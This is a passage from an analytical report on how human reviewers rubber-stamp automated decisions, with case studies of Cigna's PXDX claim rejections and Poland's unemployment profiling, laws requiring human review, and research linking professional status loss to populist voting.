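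ProPublica does not report how often medical directors refused to sign, so the override rate for PXDX is unknown. A doctor who spends about a second on a claim and does not open the file would have no basis for refusing.

### Why a cheap signature mattered

Before PXDX, a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it, so rejecting it could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars. Paying small claims was cheaper than reviewing them, so the states' review requirement protected patients even when nobody looked at their claims.

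In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for this test without review. Its officials estimated that PXDX would reject more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per rejected claim. If each rejection had needed a conventional review, Cigna would probably have lost money on them. Cigna added the test, although it had warned in a presentation of a "negative customer experience".

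Muney argued that PXDX only picked out claims Cigna already had a right to reject, and that some of the care was unnecessary or even harmful. His argument has some merit, since an insurer that pays for every test regardless of the diagnosis wastes money that its customers eventually have to pay. But a list of accepted combinations cannot take account of the individual patient, and doing so is the main reason for involving a doctor.

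Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

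Few patients persist that long. Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PXDX rejection. If patients with a good case appeal no more often than others, 19 out of 20 wrong rejections would stand. In effect, Cigna relied on patients to check its decisions, most of whom knew less about medicine than van Terheyden did.

In July 2023 patients sued Cigna in California. Crooks and Liars (2023) reports that one of them, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had been referred for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. The complaint alleges that PXDX is a scheme to deny payments "systematically, wrongfully, and automatically" and that Cigna broke a California competition law.

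Other insurers probably used systems like Cigna's. Muney said he had helped build a similar one at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives told ProPublica that others existed throughout the industry. UnitedHealthcare said its technology allowed "fast, efficient and streamlined coverage decisions" within the law, but did not directly say whether it resembled PXDX.

Modern AI could make such a system better or worse. A language model can read a patient's records for much less than a few hundred dollars, so an insurer could afford to consider each case individually. The model can also write a different, plausible explanation for every refusal. Medical directors who signed those letters without reading them would be much harder to catch than those who signed 50 identical rejections in ten seconds.

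### Poland's three profiles

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people by their supposed employment potential. A counsellor interviewed each person and completed a 24-question form, though the computer filled in eight of the answers from existing records. The software scored the answers and assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. The shares below come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

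| Profile | Intended for | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | 2–5% | Job offers and, in some cases, training or money to start a business |
| II | People who needed more support | About two-thirds | Almost everything the job centre offered |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | About 30% | A few special programmes, which many job centres hardly ran |

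The labour ministry had tuned the scoring to put predetermined proportions of people in each profile, so a person's profile depended on the ministry's plans for a limited budget as well as their own situation. The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016.

As late as 2019, the government told the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, that the counsellor made the final decision about the profile. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry data from 2015 in which counsellors had changed the computed profile in only 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch puts the rate at just under 1 in 100, based on early statistics. For the scheme as a whole, "below 4%" is a safer figure.

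Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor on average. If 0.58% of profiles were changed, a counsellor who profiled all 234 people would change one or two.

### Why counsellors seldom overruled the computer

In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions counsellors had to ask. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. A counsellor would rarely learn enough in that time to be confident that the computer was wrong.

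Changing a profile also took more effort than accepting it, because counsellors had to type a justification for any change, which the ministry could check. The software displayed a warning that it registered every change. AlgorithmWatch found that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. Counsellors could partly blame the computer if they accepted a bad profile, but not if they changed a good one. These rules made it sensible for them to accept nearly every profile, regardless of the effect on the unemployed person.

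Trust in the system seems to have mattered less. The case study *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. In a 2016 government survey, 44.6% of the 327 job centres that responded said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed.

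This differs from automation bias, which made radiologists in experiments accept wrong suggestions that they apparently found believable. Warning counsellors not to trust the computer would have changed little if they already distrusted it. They needed longer interviews and managers who would support them when they reasonably changed a decision. *How Context Matters*, a later analysis of the Polish case, argues that research on human oversight has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected conditions like these.

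### What the override rate missed

Counsellors could also influence the profile through the answers they recorded. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why someone might find it hard to take up work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor described choosing "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem was having no address, and poor job-seeking skills and self-presentation if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

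The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers so that unemployed people couldn't manipulate the result. They therefore couldn't see or correct what the counsellor had entered. Some didn't even know a profile existed. One told the researchers that the counsellor had simply started asking questions.

The override rate therefore understates the counsellors' influence. Like the loan consultants at Main Finance who altered customers' data, they could change the outcome without openly disagreeing with the system. But this was a poor check on the system, because it left no record of the disagreement and could harm the unemployed person as easily as help them. Practice also varied between offices. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer made the final decision in many areas and was one part of a wider assessment in others. On this evidence, the counsellors had more influence over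 decisions than Cigna's medical directors, who had no part in preparing the claims they rejected.

### How profiling ended

Poland's ombudsman for human rights challenged profiling in court, partly because people had no proper way to appeal against their profile. The Constitutional Tribunal's unanimous judgment, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), rejected that argument. It struck down a different provision, which had let the ministry decide by regulation what personal data the system could use, because the constitution required parliament to set this out in a statute. The tribunal gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed.

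In its full judgment, the Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) also criticised the lack of clear rules for people who wanted a different profile. But the scheme failed in court because the wrong body had made the data rules, not because counsellors were approving nearly everything. The government might have been able to save the scheme by moving those rules into a statute. Instead, it abolished profiling in June 2019, citing the judgment, the job centres' complaints and a critical report by the state auditors.

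For *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, Flaszyńska (2020) asked all 340 job centres in January 2020 whether they could still identify the people furthest from employment. All 317 that replied said they could. Unemployment was low by then, so counsellors had more time for each person, which probably helped. One office had replaced the profiles with its own letters, using A for the old profile I, B and C for II, and D for III. The ministry kept a revised questionnaire as an optional tool and left the formula for its two main scales unchanged.

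So some staff apparently still found sorting people into groups useful. Their main objection seems to have been that a profile restricted the help they could offer. In the 2016 survey, 87.8% of job centres considered the list of permitted help unsuitable. About half as many said that profiling did not help them direct support.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents and their media coverage, and finds that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what an automated system did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the organisation behind it, while a person takes the blame.

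Cigna's medical directors fit this description in part. They signed the rejection letters, and ProPublica published several of their names, some with the number of claims they had rejected. They had not designed PXDX, and the company sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared cases. But they had more control than someone with a few seconds to prevent an accident. They were doctors who signed medical judgements they hadn't made, month after month, and there is no sign that the software stopped them from opening a file. It seems fair to hold them partly responsible, as long as Cigna does not escape blame, and the patients in California did sue the company.

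In Poland some counsellors used the system to avoid blame. Flaszyńska notes that they told people their profile ruled out certain help, although the counsellors had assigned the profile themselves and could change it. Newcomers at Main Finance similarly pointed to the loan system to end arguments with customers, but they had no power to change the result.

### Who gains from the signature?

Cigna gained the most from its doctors' signatures. Muney said PXDX had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars", and the company needed a doctor's name on each rejection to satisfy, or at least appear to satisfy, the states' rules. Its customers may have gained a little if Cigna passed on some of the savings through lower premiums.

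The doctor's signature did almost nothing for patients whose claims were rejected and may have left them worse off, because people who believe a doctor has considered their case have less reason to appeal. If Cigna had written that the claim did not match its list and that no doctor had looked at the file, more patients might have objected, and Cigna would have had to defend the list itself. Removing the signature would also remove the last chance for a doctor to notice an absurd rejection, but at 1.2 seconds per claim that chance is very small.

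Regulators get a named professional to hold responsible and a rule that insurers appear to follow. This is convenient for regulators but can hide problems from them. Cigna had used PXDX for more than a decade when ProPublica described it to Maryland's insurance regulator, which then saw "some red flags". Green (2022) argues that requirements for human oversight can let public agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm that algorithms cause. Poland's labour ministry was well placed to avoid responsibility in this way, because it wrote the scoring rules while the counsellor officially made the decision. The next section examines what lawmakers have done to make such reviews genuine.

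The doctors and counsellors kept their jobs and titles, but there is very little evidence about how they felt. Two former Cigna doctors thought PXDX was unfair to patients, and one called it "very frustrating". They complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. Former employees who talk to journalists are probably unhappier than those who stay, and one of the doctors who signed most often had been at Cigna for over 30 years. In Poland the government asked job centres whether profiling was useful, but not whether counsellors still found their work meaningful. Some may have resented losing the decision, while others may have been relieved that they no longer had to refuse people help on their own authority.

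## Laws that require human review, and how to tell whether the review is real

Cigna and Poland's labour ministry could each point to a person who made the final decision, but that person had little time to look at the case. The four laws below describe such a person's duties differently, and none specifies how many of the machine's mistakes the person must catch.

| Law | What makes a decision human | Position in December 2026 |
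|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | It is not "based solely on automated processing" | In force since 2018, with an amendment under negotiation |
| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version | There is "meaningful human involvement" | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | No definition, but people must be able to oversee the system effectively | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
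| California's Senate Bill 1120 | A doctor or other qualified professional considers the patient's own history | In force since January 2025 |

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision without a human only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

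The word "solely" lets an organisation avoid the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors behind it and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

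The CJEU disagreed. A German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that if the bank relies so heavily on the score, calculating the score is itself a decision. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

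Under this reasoning, what determines the outcome matters, not who signs. But the ruling depends on that finding about the banks' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a lender that often departed from the score might fall outside it. The case also concerned a score that one company sent to another, not an employee who approves the output of the employer's own software. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided a dispute closer to that situation. Uber had dismissed drivers for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found the staff's part little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

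People subject to an automated decision also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that this includes an understandable explanation of how the agency used their data to reach the result. A loan consultant who invents a reason for a refusal, as some did at the German bank, gives the customer a false explanation instead.

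The EU may soon loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 now prohibits such decisions with some exceptions, and that the proposal would instead allow them under certain conditions. A compromise draft from April 2026 words the rule as a prohibition again but accepts the wider reading of "necessary" (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The member states settled their negotiating position in October, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

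### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already gone further, moving from a general ban on automated decisions with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Organisations must tell people about automated decisions, let them contest the result and give them access to a human. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that stricter rules apply when a decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

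For recruitment, the legal directory Chambers and Partners summarises the test as whether someone is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change it. The German bank's consultants would fail because they lacked that authority. Poland's counsellors had it, so their case would depend on whether a few minutes' involvement was genuine. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026, and a statutory code of practice is still to come, according to the law firm CMS.

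One advantage of the British approach is that it gives organisations less reason to fake human review than a ban does. A ban gives an organisation that wants to automate a strong reason to install a reviewer who does nothing, while the British rules usually let it admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. It may still prefer a token reviewer if the safeguards cost more.

### The AI Act and California's law

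Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems the EU classes as high-risk, including many used for credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and medical imaging. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The people overseeing the system must also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

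These conditions are sensible, but no overseer has to meet them yet. EU lawmakers amended the act in 2026, and the Council completed the process by adopting the changes on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The high-risk duties, most of which were due to begin in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

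California's law is narrower and more concrete. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that an insurer will refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on these grounds by itself. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by using a simple list like Cigna's. It applies to reviews both before and after treatment.

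A record showing that the doctor never opened the file would be strong evidence of a violation. But the law sets no minimum time, so a doctor who opened each file for five seconds could claim to have considered it. The law also does not cover the many employer health plans that federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

### Green's case against human oversight

All four laws assume that a competent person with enough authority can catch a machine's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that people mostly cannot do this. Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 rely on the discretion of the official using the algorithm, and seven require human input to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely.

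Some of Green's evidence shows people accepting algorithms' outputs too readily. Police officers in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Other evidence shows people doing harm by overruling the algorithm. American judges frequently reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which has raised detention rates, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm to its users does not reliably help. In several experiments, explanations increased people's trust in a recommendation even when it was wrong.

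Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may never do so.

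Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. A decision that depends on individual circumstances needs a person, while one that follows fixed rules might not. The agency would then test whether people improve the results when they work with the algorithm, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. An elected body or the public would have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has approved surveillance technology since 2018. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

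### How strong is Green's case?

Green notes one piece of contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff overruled many of them. MASAI's radiologists also rejected hundreds of the software's false alarms. So some professionals can do part of what the laws require, at least when they have their own information and time to use it.

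Working conditions were the main thing that kept Poland's counsellors from overruling an algorithm they distrusted, which suggests another reply to Green. This weakens the claim that people are incapable of oversight, but it supports Green's wider view that responsibility belongs to the leaders who design the process.

One weakness of institutional oversight is that council members and the public may know less about an algorithm than the officials who use it. But they would have weeks to judge test results for the whole system, rather than a few minutes to judge one case. Green's most useful demand is that anyone proposing a human reviewer must show that the reviewer helps. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the law in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They want regulators to set measurable standards, such as the share of errors that the human and the machine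 together must detect, instead of only requiring that a person be present.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the simplest statistic to collect. Green notes that European privacy authorities and the ICO warned organisations in their guidance that a reviewer who agrees too often may not count as a reviewer. A very low rate is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the reviewer is good or useless.

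Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 wrong. Two reviewers each change 60 decisions. One looks for mistakes and corrects 50. The other picks cases at random and, since 2% of the decisions are wrong, can expect to correct 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 mistakes.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
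| Machine errors corrected | 50 | about 1 | 0 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 10 | about 59 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 160 | about 258 | 200 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 0.6%, about the same as Poland's counsellors in 2015. One reduces the number of errors by a fifth, and the other increases it by more than a quarter. The override rate also doesn't show that even the careful reviewer misses 150 of the 200 errors.

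Requiring reviewers to override more decisions would make matters worse. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a regulator expects reviewers to change 5% of the decisions. A reviewer who picked decisions at random would change 500, correcting ten errors and spoiling 490 good decisions, which would leave 680 wrong. A perfect reviewer would change only the 200 errors, or 2%. If the developer then reduced the system's errors to 20, the perfect reviewer's rate would fall to 0.2%, which might look suspiciously low.

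An organisation does not know which 200 decisions are wrong, but it can learn a lot with little work by asking an independent expert to re-examine the 60 changed cases. The expert would find that the careful reviewer was right 50 times and the random one about once, but this check would not find the errors that either reviewer missed.

### Planting errors

An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting known mistakes in their work. If it planted 100, the careful reviewer would catch about 25 and the random reviewer usually none or one. The number planted matters because with only ten, even the careful reviewer would miss them all about one time in 18. Airport security services do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

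Margondai and colleagues recommend testing reviewers with planted errors because there is otherwise no practical way to measure "meaningful oversight". This is difficult because the errors must resemble those the system makes, and someone has to remove any that the reviewer misses before they affect anybody. A hospital would do better to use old scans with known outcomes than to risk a real patient's diagnosis.

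Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Occasional planted mistakes could remind reviewers that a good system still fails, though this isn't a reason to buy a worse one. Too many planted mistakes might lead reviewers to reject correct outputs, so the benefit needs testing.

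### Judging first, and having time to judge

A reviewer who reaches a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's answer cannot simply copy it. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved people's work with algorithms, and regards it as one of the more promising ways to strengthen oversight. In one of these experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on the AI. If an employer lets staff choose the screen they find most comfortable, they may therefore pick one that does less to prevent overreliance.

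The bigger drawback of having reviewers judge cases before they see the machine's answer is the time it takes. Suppose a case takes six minutes to judge from scratch and two to review with the machine's answer visible. For 10,000 cases, judging from scratch would take 1,000 hours and reviewing would take 333, so judging every case first would use up all the time the machine had saved. Judging a random 5% first would add only about 33 hours and would show how often the reviewer and the machine disagree when neither has influenced the other, but it would not protect the remaining 95% from automation bias.

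A minimum time per case is easier to enforce, and it would have exposed Cigna's doctors immediately. It also forces an employer to hire enough reviewers, because spending five minutes on each of 10,000 cases takes 833 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. A minimum can show that a review was fake, but meeting it doesn't prove the review was real, because a reviewer can let the time pass while doing something else. A single minimum also suits neither simple nor complicated cases well. The main argument for a minimum is that very short reviews are absurd, not that any trial has shown longer ones catch more errors.

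### Freedom to overrule

Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without suffering for it. In Poland, reviewers had to give a written justification only when they changed the system's result. An employer could remove this imbalance by also asking for short reasons in a random sample of accepted cases. It could also judge staff by whether their changes turned out to be right rather than by how many they made.

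Judges in the United States can ignore a risk score without explaining themselves to a manager, and Green's evidence suggests that many use this freedom badly. Some agencies therefore require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. Green is right that researchers should test such rules, because a requirement that stops careless overrides can also discourage justified ones. Independent checks on a sample of overrides and a sample of decisions that followed the score would show which effect was larger.

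### How airline pilots keep their skills

None of these measures will help if the reviewer no longer knows how to do the work. Airline pilots have the best-developed system for keeping up a skill at work that a machine usually does. The autopilot flies most of a typical flight, but the pilots must take over if it fails. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise it, and all 228 people on board died.

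American rules require several kinds of practice:

- An airline may not use a pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days.
- Captains take a proficiency check every year, and must also have passed a check or completed simulator training within the past six months.
- Since 2019, airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, to fly departures and arrivals by hand, and to recover from a full stall.

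The simulator sessions are the most useful comparison for other professions. Three landings every 90 days maintain a pilot's manual skills, but they rarely include a serious failure. In a simulator, an instructor can simulate one safely and see whether the pilot understands it. The session is both practice and a planted-error test, and a pilot who fails the check cannot fly passengers again until they pass.

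Research suggests that pilots most need practice in understanding failures. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Casner and others, which found that pilots' manual skills had largely survived automation, but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next had suffered more. A radiologist could get similar practice by reading a set of old scans without AI and then explaining what software had got wrong in another set. A loan officer could assess complete applications whose outcomes the bank already knows. At half a day a month, this would take about 2.5% of a full-time employee's hours.

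Flying has become much safer over the past few decades, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the pilots' practice, because aircraft, weather forecasting and air traffic control have improved too. The evidence of deskilling in other professions is also weaker than the headlines suggested. Margondai and colleagues point out that when Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell after the introduction of AI, the number of growths they found per colonoscopy and their detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Regular practice is therefore best seen as a precaution, worth taking where a person would have to take over if the system failed. A bank that would stop lending until its system came back online has less need of it.

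### When human changes make results worse

The hardest problem for all these laws is that a sincere, well-trained reviewer may still make decisions worse. Margondai and colleagues describe an analysis by Vaccaro and others (2024) that pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and people working with AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

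Combining people with AI raised performance by 0.46 where the people were better, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. These exact sizes may not carry over to today's language models, because most of the experiments used simple, older systems and their results varied widely. In a more recent study of diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 often did not use the better answer available to them. Their median score was 76%, barely above the 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

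As AI improves, more decisions will fall into the second group, and requiring a person to approve each one will take more time and do more to reduce accuracy. Green accepts that governments should rely mainly on an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. In such cases, having people thoroughly check a random sample of decisions will probably protect the public better than having them glance at every one. It would also be cheaper, and it would work even when the person affected doesn't know that something went wrong.

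Whether overrides make decisions worse, however, depends on what one measures. An algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will return to court does not weigh what detention would do to the defendant's children, and a judge who releases someone for that reason may lower the measured accuracy without making a mistake. But the judge may also have been careless or prejudiced, and one cannot tell which from the override rate. A law that reserves such decisions for people should therefore require them to record which consideration the algorithm left out, so that someone else can check whether they apply it to everyone.

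## Status loss among professionals and political stability

Two separate claims link ceremonial professions to political trouble. The first is that professionals who lose standing turn against the political order, as some factory and clerical workers already have. The second is that professionals who no longer decide anything can no longer refuse an improper order, which leaves employers and governments freer to do as they like. Either could be true without the other. A society could also have both problems, if its professionals were angry but unable to refuse improper orders.

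### Felt status and the populist vote

Most research on the first claim concerns the populist right, parties that set a pure people against a corrupt elite and appeal to national or ethnic identity. In *The Politics of Social Status*, Gidron and Hall (2017) argue that economic and cultural changes affect how much respect people believe society gives them. They used surveys that ask people to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder. Across 15 countries in 2009, the predicted chance of voting for the populist right was about 11% for people at a medium-low position and about 6% for people at a medium-high position with similar occupations, education and incomes.

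That almost doubles the chance, but about 89 in 100 people in the lower position would still have voted for someone else. People who already despise the establishment may also rate their own place in society lower, and Gidron and Hall accept that their figures cannot establish causation. Their evidence on change over time is thinner, because they could compare groups' falling status with their votes in only four countries. Between about 1990 and 2014, the self-rated social status of men without a college education fell relative to everyone else's in ten of 12 countries.

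Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, studied routine workers, whose tasks follow set procedures and who make up 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Their position is closer to that of a post-editor or an experienced loan consultant, because they keep a job while its prospects get worse. Machines seldom push them out directly. Their numbers fall mainly because people leave or retire and employers hire fewer replacements.

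Kurer used surveys that followed the same people over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare routine workers whose careers took different paths. The analysis weights respondents to account for differences between those who leave a job and those who stay. Workers who kept routine jobs but feared decline were drawn to conservative and especially right-wing populist parties, while those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands. According to the summary of an earlier talk by Kurer, *The declining middle*, support for these parties fades once voters leave routine work. Kurer suggests that ordinary welfare policy may therefore do little to stop the populist right, because unemployment benefit does not help people who still have a job but fear for their place in society.

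Automation may already have changed a person's job before a survey asks about it. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) therefore estimates which jobs each person would probably have held in the pre-automation labour market. It combines that estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was adopting robots into a score. A man with little schooling in a car-making region would get a high score even if he now drives a taxi. In 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people with higher scores supported the radical right more, even after the analysis allowed for hostility to immigrants and feelings of threatened status.

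None of these results amounts to political instability, because people who vote for a legal party are still taking part in the political order. An earlier version of the robot study, by Anelli and the same colleagues, comes closer to measuring instability. In that version, people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

### Graduates and office workers

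AI affects graduates more than robots did, but studies disagree about how graduates respond politically. In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, Knotz used a survey that asked about 1,000 people in each of 27 countries how likely they thought it was that a robot, software or AI would replace them within five years. About a third of graduates thought it likely, a similar share to that among people without a degree. The graduates who thought it likely were about three percentage points more likely to support the populist right than graduates who felt safe, but still less likely than people without a degree.

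Knotz doubts that three points would change election results on a large scale. The survey also ended just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Its questions were about losing a job rather than losing authority within one, so a loan consultant with a secure job might have answered that replacement was unlikely.

Inglese (2025, *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*) compared British people's political views before and after ChatGPT's release, according to how exposed their field of study was to AI. On two of three measures of exposure, people in more exposed fields became more favourable to redistribution, but only by 0.02 to 0.03 points on a five-point scale for a typical difference in exposure. On one measure, they also moved towards Labour by one percentage point. They did not move towards Reform UK, the country's main populist-right party, on any of the three.

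Two larger studies disagree about whether exposure to AI increases support for the populist right. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used survey data from 26 European countries and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI supported the radical right more. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that exposed workers in western Europe gave less support to the populist right, the left and redistribution, and more to the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that many exposed workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid.

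Both patterns could be real if some exposed workers expect to gain and others expect to lose. An exposure index groups a lawyer who uses AI to win more clients with one who fears being left only to sign off on its decisions. Workers' expectations may matter more than how much of their work AI could in theory take over. According to Labroots' *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026), researchers in Germany and Austria ran two surveys on whether the belief that AI replaces jobs erodes trust in democracy. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes the same link. But believing that AI replaces jobs in general is different from losing one's own authority.

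On this evidence, AI has not yet produced a political revolt among graduates. No one has properly tested the first claim, however. A proper test would follow professionals who keep their jobs but lose their decisions to AI, and compare their politics before and after the change with those of colleagues who still make the decisions.

### Why professionals may react differently

Graduates are usually more liberal on cultural questions than people without degrees, so those who are discontented may be less likely to turn to the populist right. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) reports that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. It attributes this to where certain occupations cluster rather than to ideology. County results cannot show how the exposed workers themselves voted.

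Professionals also know better what has happened to them. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, suggest that workers hurt by technology often blame immigration or foreign trade because technological change is gradual and hard to see, people readily blame outsiders, and politicians find other targets more rewarding. A translator whose agency sends a machine draft at a lower rate probably knows the cause. Professionals may instead direct their anger at AI companies and their own employers, as thousands of mathematicians did when they signed September's declaration.

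PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* reports that Piero Stanig, one of the researchers behind the robot study, suspects automation helped the right partly because labour unions had declined. Most professions, by contrast, still have associations that can lobby for licensing rules or better contracts. This gives members an alternative to voting against the whole system, though an association can also move to the extremes along with its members.

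Professionals would lose status for a different reason than working-class men did. Gidron and Hall argue that working-class men lost esteem partly because society came to value advanced skills more than hard work. Professionals gained esteem from that change, but they would lose it if AI made their skills common. People with something to lose may be the most receptive to the far right, and Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* describes the far right's core supporters as such people. The liberal politics of graduates today may therefore not be a reliable guide to how they would vote after a long decline in status.

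Finally, Gallego and Kurer conclude that more people gained from computers than lost, and that those who gained tend to support the status quo. It is not yet known whether AI will leave a similar majority of satisfied professionals, and the first claim probably depends on this more than on any other open question.

### German professionals between the wars

The best-known case of professionals turning against a democracy is Germany after the First World War. Konrad Jarausch's *The Unfree Professions* (1990) follows lawyers, secondary-school teachers and engineers through the period. The inflation of 1923 destroyed many families' savings. The number of lawyers grew by around half from just before the war to 1933, while the Depression left fewer clients who could pay. The government cut the salaries of civil servants, including teachers, by about a fifth in 1930 and 1931, and young teachers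 waited years for a permanent post. Many engineers had no work.

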